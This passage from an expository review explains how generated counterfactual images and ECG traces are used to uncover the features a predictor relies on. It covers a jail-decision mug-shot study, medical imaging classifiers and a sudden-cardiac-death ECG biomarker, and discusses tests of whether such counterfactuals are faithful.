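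Ludwig and Mullainathan changed the training data instead. They paired each jailed defendant with a released one who had the same grooming rating, and trained a new predictor on only these pairs. If judges jail 30 out of 100 scruffy defendants and 20 out of 100 tidy ones, for example, pairing leaves 30 jailed and 30 released scruffy defendants, and 20 jailed and 20 released tidy ones. Half of each group is now jailed, so grooming no longer helps to predict the outcome. They also matched the pairs on skin tone, which correlates with grooming.

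The new predictor's morphs ranged from about 7% to 27% predicted risk. Another 52 people described them with words such as "wider", "rounded", "big" and "jaw". About 22% of the comments described a feature that Ludwig and Mullainathan call "heavy-faced" or "full-faced". The heavier face had the lower predicted risk.

Independent ratings of real mug shots again supported the name. Predicted risk was 2.17 points lower for each standard deviation increase in heaviness. These predictions came from the original predictor, so the finding is not limited to the retrained one. Heaviness explained 3.8% of the variation in predicted risk, more than grooming did, although people named it second. The order in which people discover features depends on how easily they notice them as well as on how much the predictor uses them.

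*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* is a useful outside summary of the procedure, but it overstates how clean the morphs are.

This 2025 survey describes them as changing only the features that matter to the predictor. That is the aim, but Ludwig and Mullainathan noticed slight differences in grooming, and perhaps in age, in some of the second set. Noisy ratings are a likely cause. Each training photograph had only about three ratings, which gives a reliability of about 0.34 by the same formula. Two defendants with the same rating could therefore differ a good deal in how well-groomed they were.

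In principle, one could repeat the process to find a third and fourth feature. Each new feature adds another rating on which the pairs must match, so suitable pairs become harder to find. The number of possible rounds is an open question.

### From the predictor to the judges

A feature can correlate with the predictor's mistakes instead of the judges' decisions, so Ludwig and Mullainathan also compared the ratings with the judges' actual decisions. The best-groomed quarter of defendants went to jail 5.5 percentage points less often than the worst-groomed quarter. The quarter with the heaviest faces went to jail 7 points less often than the quarter with the thinnest.

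Both gaps are larger than the 4.8-point gap between violent and nonviolent arrests, a comparison that Ludwig and Mullainathan emphasise. The comparison is not quite fair, because comparing the top and bottom quarters leaves out the middle half of defendants, while the comparison of charges includes all of them. The two features together explain only 0.6% of the variation in decisions.

The evidence is firmer for heavy faces than for well-groomed ones. Without controls, each extra point on the rating scale went with a jailing rate 2.3 percentage points lower for heaviness and 2.0 lower for grooming. With controls for the other named features and people's guesses, the difference was still 2.2 percentage points for heaviness but only 1.0 for grooming, with a standard error of 0.5. Some of the apparent advantage of being well-groomed therefore seems to come from other features that go with it.

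Researchers who run many analyses on the same data can get results that hold only in that data, so Ludwig and Mullainathan had locked away some of the cases. After the journal accepted the article, they repeated their main analyses on those cases and got similar results for both new features, though a few of the figures for known features changed. The locked set included 4,759 arrests from the last six months of the period, when the jailing rate was only 15.2%. Repeating the analyses on locked-away cases is a good check against chance findings, but all the cases came from one county.

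### What practitioners knew

To see whether people who work in the courts already knew about these features, Ludwig and Mullainathan asked 15 staff members at a public defender's office and a legal aid society how judges decide whom to jail. The staff talked about prior records and about judges misunderstanding the law or failing to appreciate the social circumstances behind a criminal record. The only aspect of defendants' appearance they mentioned was race.

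The same 15 practitioners then looked at pairs of real mug shots and made 360 guesses about whom the judge had jailed. Asked afterwards what mattered in a defendant's appearance, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face. Their guesses explained 1.65% of the variation in these jailing decisions, almost the same as the predictor's 1.66%. Together, the two explained 3.38%, about the sum of the separate figures. If the practitioners had used the same cues as the predictor, the combined figure would have been well below that sum.

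This suggests that the practitioners and the predictor each detected something in the faces that the other missed. But the estimates are imprecise because there were only 360 guesses. After controls, defendants whom the practitioners expected to go to jail were jailed 29 percentage points more often, with a standard error of 16 points. The sample also included no judges or prosecutors, so the study is weak evidence that the two features are new to everyone in the courts.

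### Would changing the face change the decision?

Well-groomed defendants may differ from others in other ways that matter to a judge, so Ludwig and Mullainathan controlled for drug arrests and for raters' impressions of each defendant's mental health and social class. They also controlled for how baby-faced each defendant looked, because earlier studies had linked baby faces to milder judgements. Both features remained related to the predictor's scores and to the judges' decisions.

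The control for social class is the least convincing of these, because an impression from a photograph is a poor measure of income. Income matters because people who could not pay bail count as jailed.

Ludwig and Mullainathan also ran an experiment with online participants. They morphed synthetic faces to look more or less well-groomed, or more or less heavy-faced, and randomly assigned each face a criminal charge and a prior record. The participants saw two defendants at a time and said which they would be more likely to detain if they were the judge. They tended to choose the one with the more serious record, which suggests they took the task seriously. With the records held equal, they also tended to choose the less well-groomed or less heavy-faced defendant.

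Because faces were randomly paired with records, differences in the records cannot explain this result. The faces were synthetic, so speech or confident behavior in court cannot explain it either. The effect must come from appearance, but it could come from another aspect of appearance that the morphs changed at the same time. The effects were modest. Changing a defendant's grooming had the same effect as moving the defendant 4 percentile points in predicted rearrest risk, and changing heaviness had the same effect as moving the defendant 6 points.

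The participants who chose between two pictures online were not judges, so a conclusive test would require a field experiment. Ludwig and Mullainathan suggest varying the size of the screen on which judges see defendants in video hearings, or changing how well-groomed defendants are before they go to court.

### How much is still unnamed

Together, the named features, including sex and people's guesses, explain 27.3% of the variation in the predictor's scores. Sex alone accounts for 19.5%, while grooming and heaviness contribute only about 5 percentage points. Dell and Rambachan treat the 27% as a measure of how complete the list of features is and conclude that most of what the predictor uses remains unnamed.

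The judges' decisions give a somewhat better picture, because noise in the predictor's scores does not count there. The named features together explain 2.18% of the variation in decisions, and adding the predictor raises this to 3.87%. The predictor therefore adds 1.69 percentage points that the named features do not explain, about half of the 3.31% that it explains alone. By this rough calculation, the unnamed part of the useful signal is closer to half than to three-quarters.

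The data are public, but no independent team seems to have published a reanalysis or a replication in another county. In their 2026 lecture, Dell and Rambachan present the study as a leading example and describe its result as a possible mechanism for judges' errors. They also warn, about machine-generated hypotheses in general, that testing many will turn up some that fit by luck and that the best performers in a test will usually look better than they are.

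Both warnings apply only mildly here, because people named the two features before anyone compared them with the decisions. Dell and Rambachan mention a system that produced 3,296 candidates, of which 13 survived correction for multiple testing. A standard correction for that many tests requires an association to be about 4.3 times its standard error. Heaviness would pass easily at 6.5 and grooming narrowly at 4.6, but grooming falls to about 2 when the controls are included.

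### Could newer models do the work?

Ludwig and Mullainathan suggested that language models able to process images might one day replace the people who name the differences. This would be cheaper, but Dell and Rambachan caution that people and language models may identify different things in the same examples.

Another suggestion was to make the counterfactual faces with text-to-image models. An experiment in *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) shows one way this can go wrong. The researchers asked an image model to make people in photographs look either innocent or criminal, and a classifier could tell the two versions apart with about 97% accuracy. They looked at the pictures and found that the model had added police booking placards, identifying text and mug-shot backgrounds to the "criminal" versions. These additions could explain the classifier's accuracy even if the faces had not changed.

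They rewrote the prompt to forbid such additions. Under the original prompt, the model also often refused to edit the photographs. It refused 79.3% of requests to make Black people look criminal and 17.3% of requests to make them look innocent. Refusals on this scale would badly distort a study of the Mecklenburg County arrests, where about 69% of the defendants were Black.

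## Counterfactuals for medical images and heart tracings

Doctors know many signs of disease and can check a medical counterfactual against them, whereas nobody can check an altered mug shot this way. If a network recognises cataracts by the cloudy spokes they form in the lens, its counterfactuals should add or remove spokes. When a counterfactual shows an unexpected change, a doctor can often tell whether it might be a sign of disease or just reflects how the picture was taken.

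### Swelling in a flat photograph

Diabetes can make the centre of the retina swell, which can lead to blindness. A three-dimensional scan shows the swelling, but screening usually relies on ordinary photographs. Doctors check these for yellow fatty deposits called hard exudates, which are an unreliable sign of swelling. A network trained on doctors' readings of the photographs had an AUC of 0.74, while the same kind of network trained on photographs labelled from the scans reached 0.85. The photographs therefore seemed to contain information that doctors were missing.

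Narayanaswamy, Venugopalan and colleagues (2020), in *Scientific Discovery by Generating Counterfactuals using Image Translation*, used a CycleGAN, a pair of generators in which one makes diseased retinas look healthy and the other does the reverse. Training penalises the pair if passing a photograph through both generators fails to reproduce the original. Applying a generator up to four times in a row exaggerated its changes until people could see them. Hard exudates appeared or disappeared, as expected. The area around the fovea, the point of sharpest vision, also became lighter in the diseased versions and darker in the healthy ones.

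To test this on real photographs, Narayanaswamy and colleagues measured the average red, green and blue in ten concentric circles around the fovea. A small network given only these 30 numbers and whether exudates were present had an AUC of 0.822, compared with 0.847 for the original network, which was given the pixels. The small network therefore achieved 93% of the original's improvement over chance (0.5). But two predictors can have similar AUCs for different reasons, so the result doesn't prove that the original network used the brightness around the fovea. The generators had also learned the difference between diseased and healthy retinas without using the original network, so the researchers could only check afterwards that its scores changed in the expected direction.

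### Known signs and eyeliner

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, used a generator that learns from the classifier. They applied StylEx, which changes one feature at a time, to eight prediction tasks on photographs of the outer eye, photographs of the retina and chest X-rays. They chose only tasks that a classifier could do well, with an AUC of about 0.8 or more. A panel that included an eye doctor, a radiologist, engineers and social scientists then discussed what each change showed. These are some of the results:

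| Image | Prediction | Change that raised the score | Panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer eye | Cataract | Spokes in the lens, dimmer red reflection | Known signs |
| Outer eye | Low haemoglobin | Fainter vessels over the white of the eye | Known sign |
| Outer eye | Low haemoglobin | Thicker eyeliner | Confounder |
| Outer eye | High blood sugar | Paler eyelid margins | Possible new sign |
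| Retina | Smoking | Wider veins | Known sign |
| Retina | High blood pressure | Narrower small arteries | Known sign |
| Chest X-ray | Abnormality | Larger left ventricle | Known sign |
| Chest X-ray | Abnormality | Change in exposure | Probable confounder |

The known signs are good evidence that the method can find real features, since nobody had told the generator about them. The eyeliner is just as informative about the classifier. Low haemoglobin is common among women of reproductive age, who are also more likely to wear eyeliner, and adding eyeliner raised the classifier's estimate that the patient was female. The exposure of an X-ray may matter because hospitals often use portable machines, whose images vary more in exposure, for patients too ill to leave their beds. The paper attributes higher scores to underexposure in one passage and to overexposure in another.

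The panel suggested that pale eyelid margins might come from disease of the oil glands in the eyelids, which is more common in people with diabetes. Nobody has tested this, and Lang and colleagues warn against using the sign alone for screening.

Some changes had the opposite effect to the one the panel expected. A pale ring around the cornea and higher long-term blood sugar both usually come with age, yet a thicker ring lowered the predicted chance of high blood sugar. The panel pointed out that the photographs came from a screening programme that refers its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remained may have been unusually healthy. In the X-rays, higher collarbones lowered the predicted chance that the patient was Black, although two of the panel's arguments, one about bedside X-rays and one about bone density, implied the opposite. The panel suggested that the mix of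 patients in the training data might be responsible.

These explanations may be right, but the panel thought of them after seeing the direction of each effect, and a group of experts can probably find a plausible reason for either direction. The experts also saw some changes clearly in the animations but could not describe or explain them.

### Five classifiers of skin cancer

A formula can change a property such as colour, so researchers can test a counterfactual without a generator. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues did this in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), a study of five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless look-alikes. Two of the classifiers were smartphone apps.

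For each classifier, they trained a version of progressive exaggeration, modified to change a feature only if doing so moves the score in the requested direction. They made a benign and a malignant version of each photograph and compared the two, because any distortion the generator adds to every image should appear in both. Two dermatologists independently judged thousands of these pairs in random order, without knowing which version was which. The dermatologists said which lesion looked more like melanoma and recorded every difference they noticed, with no fixed list to choose from.

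A darker lesion was the most frequent difference for all five classifiers, and it usually raised the score for cancer, as it would raise a dermatologist's suspicion. The exception was the classifier ModelDerm on images from a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument whose images were not in its training data. The classifiers also responded to the skin around the lesion, including its hair, brown spots and texture. DeGrave and colleagues found no medical literature showing that dermatologists commonly use these signs.

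One of the differences was a pinker background. Because the tint often covered the whole picture, it looked like an effect of lighting or camera settings. DeGrave and colleagues therefore shifted the colour of 20,260 real images and recalculated the scores. Pinker images got more benign scores from DeepDerm, by up to 0.17, and more malignant scores from Scanoma, one of the apps. Both changes were in the same direction as in the counterfactuals. This is strong evidence that colour affects the scores, but they could not test most of the other features this way, because no formula can add an irregular pigment network to a mole without changing anything else.

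Darker background skin raised the score for cancer, most noticeably for a classifier trained only on light skin. The generator may have mixed skin tone with lighting, so we can't tell from the counterfactuals which one raised the score. Sensitivity to either would be worrying, since a classifier could be biased against dark skin directly, or indirectly because cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately.

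A faint change can have a large effect on the score, so how often the dermatologists noticed a feature is only a rough guide to its importance. They also discarded images with visible flaws before the comparison, so the findings cover only the cases where the generator worked well. Scanoma agreed best with the dermatologists about which lesion looked malignant, but other classifiers were more accurate, so a predictor can evidently use familiar signs and still be worse at the task.

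Recent studies have moved to diffusion models. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (2025) uses the gradients of robust disease classifiers to guide a diffusion model, which adds lesions to a healthy retina while preserving the blood vessels that identify the patient. Experts in a user study judged the images realistic. This is stronger evidence that the generator makes good images than that the explanation is correct, because the classifier might be responding to something other than the lesions.

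In *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (2026), three pathologists compared microscope images of tumours with their counterfactuals and used a prepared list to record the features they saw. They examined 52 image sequences for a genetic subtype of cancer and 32 for types of lung cancer. A list makes answers easy to compare and is enough to check whether a classifier uses textbook features. The dermatologists' open-ended descriptions are better for finding a shortcut that nobody thought to list.

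### Heartbeats with known answers

An electrocardiogram, or ECG, records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. A standard ECG has twelve leads, each showing the voltage from a different angle. In each heartbeat, a small P wave appears as the upper chambers activate, followed by a tall spike called the R wave as the lower chambers activate. A broad T wave then appears as those chambers recover. The R wave and the small dips beside it form the QRS complex.

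An ECG, like a photograph, is a list of numbers. At 500 measurements a second, a common rate, a ten-second recording from twelve leads contains 60,000 numbers. Averaging two heartbeats whose spikes come at different moments gives two spikes of half the height, just as blending two faces with different hairlines gives two faint hairlines.

ECGs, unlike most photographs, also let researchers train a predictor to estimate a feature that software can measure directly, such as the height of the T wave, and then check whether the counterfactuals change that feature. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Generative counterfactual framework for explainable artificial intelligence-ECG predictions*, trained six such predictors. Three estimated the heights of the P, R and T waves. The others estimated the PR interval (from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex), the RR interval (between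 one R wave and the next) and how much the RR interval varies. They then used StyleGAN2 to make versions of each ECG with higher and lower predicted values.

Raising the scores produced taller P, R and T waves, longer RR intervals and a more variable rhythm, and lowering them did the reverse. Two other predictors covered high blood potassium and atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the heart's upper chambers. Counterfactuals for high potassium had taller T waves and wider QRS complexes, while those for atrial fibrillation gradually lost their P waves. All these changes match textbook descriptions of the ECG.

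The test shows that the counterfactuals change the right quantity in the right direction, but it is less informative about whether they also change other quantities. A counterfactual that made the R wave taller and also lengthened the PR interval would pass, even though the predictor estimates only R-wave height. Lee and colleagues report that all the measured differences were statistically significant, but even tiny differences are significant when there are many recordings. With 10,000 pairs, an average change of one-twentieth of a standard deviation would be five times its standard error. A stricter test would compare the change in the target quantity with the changes in all the others.

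### Predicting sudden cardiac death

Ziad Obermeyer, Sendhil Mullainathan and three colleagues used the same approach on a question without a known answer. Their Nature article, *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning* (June 2026), follows the plan of the mug-shot study, which Mullainathan also worked on.

Sudden cardiac death usually results from a dangerous heart rhythm, which an implanted defibrillator can stop. Doctors decide who should get one mainly by using ultrasound to measure the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. Many people who die suddenly had a normal result or never had the test, and most of the defibrillators implanted because of a poor result never fire.

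Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology* reports that the researchers matched more than 440,000 ECGs from roughly 180,000 patients in one Swedish region to death certificates. They trained an ordinary 64-layer network to predict sudden cardiac death within a year, and combined its score with those of models trained to estimate the ejection fraction and to compare causes of death. As in the mug-shot study, they kept part of the data, here 40%, locked away until after the article's peer review.

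The locked data included 119,541 recordings from 35,885 patients under 80. Patient Care Online's *Artificial Intelligence ECG Model Identifies Patients at Higher Risk* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.872. For the 2.2% of recordings with the highest scores, the annual rate of sudden cardiac death was 7.0%, compared with 4.6% for patients with a low ejection fraction. Of the high-risk group, 86.1% had no record of a low ejection fraction. This predictor is much stronger than the one for jailing, so its gradient should contain less noise.

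### Morphing a heartbeat

The generator was a variational autoencoder, according to the podcast Code & Cure. Its encoder let the researchers start from a real low-risk patient's ECG, whereas the mug-shot study began with synthetic faces. They then changed the heartbeat in small steps that raised the predictor's score, turning the low-risk trace into a high-risk one.

Many of the changes were familiar to cardiologists, including a shift in the heart's electrical axis, the overall direction in which the signal travels. The researchers say nobody had previously described another change, which appeared in aVL, a lead that views the heart from the direction of the left shoulder. The trace dropped sharply after the peak of the R wave in the low-risk heartbeat, but the end of the R wave was slurred in the high-risk one. Obermeyer and Gossen say the signal "peters out" in *The reinvention of medicine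 with AI*, a 2026 slide presentation.

Variational autoencoders tend to blur their output, so if the discovery is itself a loss of sharpness, the generator could have produced it. Comparing the two ends of a morph removes this problem if the generator blurs every heartbeat equally. But it might blur unusual heartbeats more than typical ones, and high-risk heartbeats are unusual. The important test is therefore on real recordings, which don't pass through the generator.

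The researchers measured slurring on real recordings using first and second differences. The first difference is the change in voltage from one measurement to the next, and the second difference is the change in that change. A sharp ending might run through 0.4, 0.1, −0.2 and 0 millivolts, which gives first differences of −0.3, −0.3 and 0.2 and second differences of 0 and 0.5. A slurred ending of 0.4, 0.25, 0.1 and 0 has first differences of −0.15, −0.15 and −0.1 and second differences of 0 and 0.05. Slurring makes both differences smaller in size. Obermeyer and Gossen report that these measures predict sudden death or dangerous rhythms in data from Sweden, Taiwan and California.

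### What the referees asked

Nature published the referees' reports and the researchers' replies in a *Peer Review File*. Its figures come from 89,414 Swedish recordings that the researchers used before they opened the locked data. The predictor's AUC at that stage was 0.837.

One referee called the change in aVL "striking and almost startling" and doubited that a single lead could matter so much. A generative model might produce different changes from a different starting ECG, so the referee asked whether the researchers had repeated the experiment. They replied that they had run it several times and that the changes in aVL were consistently the most visible. In their reply, they did not say how many times they had run it or mention any independent readers, like the strangers who described the morphed faces.

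The researchers then calculated the two measures of slurring in every lead, and also trained a separate network on each lead alone. Four of the twelve leads show the pattern:

| Lead | AUC of first difference | AUC of second difference | AUC of network using this lead only |
|---|---|---|---|
| aVL | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| III | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| V5 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| aVR | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.82 |

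The slurring in aVL was easy for people to see, but it predicted death no better than slurring in most other leads. The researchers wrote that this challenged their prior belief, and they now think the sign reflects a process throughout the heart muscle. The morphs had correctly pointed to slurring but given a misleading impression of where it mattered.

Slurring also accounts for only a small part of the predictor's performance. Among the 1.8% of recordings with the most slurring in aVL, the annual rate of sudden cardiac death was 1.4% by the first difference and 1.6% by the second. This is about three times the average rate of 0.52%, but the full predictor found a group of the same size with a rate of 6.1%. In lead aVR, the first difference was useless, yet a network given only that lead had an AUC of 0.82, so it must have used something else. The researchers say they present the measures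 as a source of ideas about physiology, not for their predictive power.

The other referee noted that the change in aVL is related to axis deviation and to a known block in the heart's wiring, and asked how much it adds. The researchers responded by comparing slurring and axis in regressions that also controlled for heart rate and the standard intervals. When the first difference in aVL was one standard deviation smaller, the annual rate of sudden cardiac death was 0.10 percentage points higher (standard error about 0.03). The corresponding figure for the axis was 0.08 points. They concluded that slurring adds about as much independent information as the axis.

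This holds for the first difference but less clearly for the second. In aVL, the second difference was associated with a rise of only 0.03 points, about as large as its standard error. The second difference did better at predicting recorded episodes of dangerous rhythms.

The researchers also considered whether cardiologists already knew the sign by another name. One known warning sign is extra notches in the QRS complex, but notches should make the differences larger, and the high-risk heartbeats had smaller ones. Another is tiny signals after the QRS complex, but these are too faint to see on a standard ECG.

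### The United States and Taiwan

The first referee considered the tests in other countries "forced", because they measured different things in different kinds of patients. The American data recorded not deaths but ventricular fibrillation and ventricular tachycardia, the rhythms that can cause sudden death. The Taiwanese data compared 96 future cardiac arrests with about 4,000 controls from a hospital's emergency patients. The researchers added warnings about these differences but kept the tests in the main article. They argued that success with several definitions of sudden cardiac death is reassuring because no single definition is perfect.

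The final AUCs were 0.822 in the United States and 0.767 in Taiwan, according to Patient Care Online. In the American data, the 2.2% of recordings with the highest scores had a 29.1% annual rate of dangerous rhythms, compared with 3.8% overall. The Taiwanese registry also allowed a check on whether the predictor simply recognises very ill people. In the version the referees saw, the predictor's AUC was only 0.585 for cardiac arrests not caused by a dangerous rhythm, so it seems to respond mainly to the kind of risk that a defibrillator can treat.

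The predictor ranks patients well in other countries, but a fixed threshold flags very different proportions of them. When the researchers applied the Swedish threshold to American recordings, it marked 22.6% as high-risk, compared with 1.8% in Sweden. They attribute the difference to the American population having more illness and a wider spread of risk. American hospitals have a financial incentive to record dangerous rhythms, which may help explain why the predictor forecast those rhythms better there than in Sweden.

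The second referee was disappointed that the researchers did not release the trained network. The researchers said they would prefer to release it but were uncertain how European privacy law would apply. Turning a counterfactual into a named feature makes the finding easier to check, because anyone with ECGs and outcomes can calculate the slurring measures without the network.

### From the sign to the heart

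The researchers suspect that the slurring comes from fibrosis, a fine scarring that scatters the electrical signal as it crosses the heart muscle. Scattered signals could also set off a dangerous rhythm. In a group of patients with heart MRI scans, mild, diffuse scarring appeared only in those at high risk, and in only a third of them. Obermeyer told Scientific American that the link is preliminary and that biopsies have yet to confirm it.

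Some evidence also suggests that the predictor finds patients whom treatment could help. High-risk patients who already had a defibrillator were 54.4% less likely than expected to have a sudden cardiac death. Doctors had chosen these patients for reasons the data may not fully capture, so the researchers call for randomised trials.

Obermeyer and Gossen describe a planned study in Sweden, the United States and Taiwan. Researchers will run the predictor on stored ECGs, then ask a random sample of high-risk patients and some low-risk ones to wear a recorder for two to four weeks, to see who develops dangerous rhythms. This will test the predictor's scores, but to test the slurring itself, researchers would also need to compare patients with similar scores and different amounts of slurring.

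## Do generated counterfactuals show what the predictor uses?

The ECG morphs correctly showed that slurring mattered but were misleading about where, and the researchers discovered this only by measuring real recordings. A counterfactual can mislead in this way even when it looks perfectly realistic and the predictor's score changes as requested.

A generative model can make realistic counterfactuals without using a predictor, so realism is not evidence of what a predictor uses. *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) starts from two sets of medical images, such as images of healthy people and of patients. Its network separates the features that both sets share from those that distinguish them, then swaps only the distinguishing ones. He and Gori see working without a classifier as an advantage, because counterfactuals that depend on one inherit its biases. But their images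 show how the two groups differ, which may not be what a particular classifier uses. The images would probably also change the decision of any accurate classifier, so a high flip rate would not show that they explain that classifier.

### Features the generator cannot draw

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* criticizes generative methods for explaining one black box with another. When an altered scan shows an unexpected change, the cause could be the classifier, the generator or the search. The problem is worst when the generator cannot produce a feature. For example, a generator trained without the retinal classifier produced only images of healthy eyes.

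StylEx deals with this by training the generator together with the classifier. An easier check is to pass many real photographs through the generator and compare the predictor's scores for the originals and the reconstructions. If the two sets of scores correlate only weakly, the generator is losing something the predictor uses. Chowdhury and colleagues raise a related concern that encoders can bias the search if they aren't aligned with the classifier.

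Counterfactuals can also be made without a generator. The method in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals* starts with a scan classified as healthy and finds the most similar scan classified as diseased. In the diseased scan, it locates a small set of pixels that is enough for the diagnosis even when all other pixels are set to a blank value. It then moves the pixels inside a small rectangle of the healthy scan towards the values of those pixels until the classification changes. If that fails, it tries a larger rectangle. In tests on 560 brain scans and 277 pictures of skin lesions, the results stayed closer to the originals than those of generative methods.

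No generator can distort these images, but the altered patch need not look like a tumour, which is the kind of problem generators were meant to solve. The researchers say it doesn't have to, because they want to expose cases where a meaningless change is enough to change the prediction. This is a reasonable way to audit a classifier, but it is much less useful for finding a feature that people can name. For example, a rectangle of borrowed pixel values can't make a face heavier.

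### Features that change together

A generator learns which features go together in its training photographs and may be unable to change one without the other. Suppose one number in the code controls both beard and age, adding three units of age for each unit of beard, and the predictor responds only to beards. The generator's Jacobian is then the column (1, 3) and the predictor's gradient is (1, 0), so a latent step changes the face in the direction

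JJᵀ∇m = (1, 3).

The man's beard gets slightly fuller and he looks much older. People comparing the two faces would name age, which the predictor ignores.

Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, measured this kind of mixing. They trained a diffusion model with seven controls, one for each sign on a melanoma checklist. They turned up one control at a time, holding the other six, the starting noise and the target colour constant. A separately trained network then measured all seven signs in the resulting images. The pigmentation control raised pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations but raised another sign, a blue-whitish veil, by 7.2. Three of the seven controls were not reliably the strongest influence on their own sign.

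One reply is to search along separate directions. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) extend a method that Bender and Morik presented earlier that year, which edits a photograph's CLIP coordinates along one direction at a time. They tested the new method, DiDAE, on a classifier of blond hair trained almost entirely on portraits of blond women and dark-haired men. An older method with a single direction changed hair, sex and make-up together. DiDAE made two attempts per portrait, which changed hair colour and sex separately.

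DiDAE could do this because the portraits came with labels for those attributes. An unknown feature has no labels, so one has to look for real photographs in which only one of the candidate features is present, such as young men with beards and old men without. If only the bearded men get high scores, age does not explain them.

### Adversarial changes in realistic images

A generator removes changes that look like static, but a predictor can also behave erratically among realistic images. Suppose b is the amount of beard, from 0 to 1, and the predictor's score is

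b + 0.2 sin(100b).

The score generally rises with the amount of beard, b, but with small dips. A man with b = 0.34 scores 0.45, and we want a counterfactual that scores above 0.5. At that point the score falls as b increases, so the search trims the beard to 0.33, where the score is 0.53. Both faces are realistic and the decision has changed, but the counterfactual suggests that a neat beard counts against a man with judges, or at least with the predictor, which is the opposite of the general pattern.

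In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) test for such accidents with a second network. They train it from a different random start to imitate the original classifier, so it should learn the same general pattern but not the same ripples. In the example, a copy that had learned only the trend would score the trimmed beard at 0.33, and the counterfactual would fail the test. A copy works better than an independently trained classifier for finding quirks, because a quirk that affects the scores of real images should carry over to the copy.

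Some popular methods did badly. On one set of portraits, the diffusion method DiME changed the classifier's decision in 88.5% of cases, but only 12.4% of those counterfactuals also changed the copy's decision. Bender and Morik multiply the two rates to get the non-adversarial flip rate, which is only about 11% here.

The 2025 paper's own method, SCE, is the slower forerunner of SCE-LITE-HQ. It follows the gradient of a smoothed copy of the classifier, which averages out many of the ripples. On the same portraits it changed 94% of decisions, and the separate copy used for checking confirmed all of these changes. The test may favour SCE, because SCE also searches on a copy of the classifier. In an experiment with artificial pictures, removing the generator lowered the share of confirmed changes from 96.1% to 41.4%.

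Some adversarial patterns work on many networks at once, so they can still fool a referee. Bender and colleagues acknowledged this in the 2026 paper after looking at unselected examples. On the blond-hair portraits, SCE passed the referee's test in 96.5% of attempts, but often by painting masks and odd textures onto faces. DiDAE passed in only 58.9%, but its pictures looked more like ordinary photographs with a different hair colour or sex. They conclude that their automatic measures are necessary but not sufficient.

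### Several answers for one image

A single photograph can have many counterfactuals, each showing a different way to change the score. One reason is that a class can contain several distinct types of image. *DifCluE* (2025) groups the codes of a class's members into clusters so that each cluster can supply its own counterfactual. A set of counterfactuals should together reveal all the relevant features, and each should ideally change a single concept, according to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026).

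SCE pursues this by blocking the directions it has already used. For a smile classifier, it found two ways to lower the score. One covered the smile with heavy make-up, and the other outlined the face in black and left the smile alone. To measure variety, Bender and colleagues describe each change by a list of attributes and calculate

1 − cos(Δ₁, Δ₂),

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes in two counterfactuals for the same photograph. The result is 0 if both change the same attributes in the same proportions and 1 if the changes are unrelated. SCE averaged 0.73 on the smile task, compared with 0.19 to 0.42 for three earlier methods, which vary only by chance.

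A method that changes one feature at a time can also get a low flip rate because it separates features well. If a predictor gives two features about equal weight, changing just one leaves the score near the threshold, and whether the decision flips is then largely luck.

For the mug shots, the variety was less of a problem because each participant saw 50 pairs that started from different faces. Participants would have been unlikely to name a feature that raised the score in only a few pairs, however much it mattered for those faces.

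### Planting a shortcut

The most direct test is to make the predictor rely on a known feature and see whether the counterfactuals reveal it. For the 2025 paper, Bender and colleagues added a mark like a copyright tag to the corner of portraits so that it correlated with smiling. They also used microscope images of tissue where all the tumours came from one hospital and all the healthy samples from another, so a classifier could succeed by recognising the hospital.

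They then worked out which feature dominated the classifier's decisions. The dominant rate in the table is how often the counterfactuals changed that feature, divided by how often it actually dominated. A faithful method should score about 100%.

| Images | Method | Flip rate | Changes confirmed by the copy | Dominant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged portraits | DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 74.7% |
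| Tagged portraits | FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 86.6% |
| Tagged portraits | ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 70.0% |
| Tagged portraits | SCE | 94.0% | 100% | 81.7% |
| Tissue | DiME | 93.0% | 44.6% | 2.1% |
| Tissue | FastDiME | 77.5% | 60.0% | 64.5% |
| Tissue | ACE | 56.5% | 29.2% | 12.8% |
| Tissue | SCE | 53.0% | 100% | 64.8% |

DiME had by far the highest flip rate on the tissue images but almost never changed the feature that mattered. SCE had the lowest flip rate there and did best on both other measures, so choosing between the methods by flip rate would have meant picking the wrong one.

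One can also check whether the counterfactuals help to repair the classifier. A teacher looks at each one and decides whether the image really changed in the property that the classifier is meant to detect. If only the tag changed, the image goes back into the training set with its original label. After retraining, the gain is

(accuracy after − accuracy before) / (error before),

measured on real images in which the shortcut no longer works. Raising accuracy from 80% to 90%, for example, is a gain of 50%. On the tagged portraits, DiME's counterfactuals produced a gain of 3%, ACE's 38% and SCE's 70%.

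An adversarial pattern is less likely to pass this test, because training on it teaches the classifier nothing about tags or hospitals. The test reversed the earlier result on the blond-hair portraits, where DiDAE's counterfactuals gave an average gain of 35.5% and SCE's gave 23.4% in a single run. But the teacher in these experiments was usually another network trained on data without the shortcut, which a real user wouldn't have. The jail predictor can't have such a teacher, because nobody knows which features it is supposed to use.

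### Predictors trained on scrambled answers

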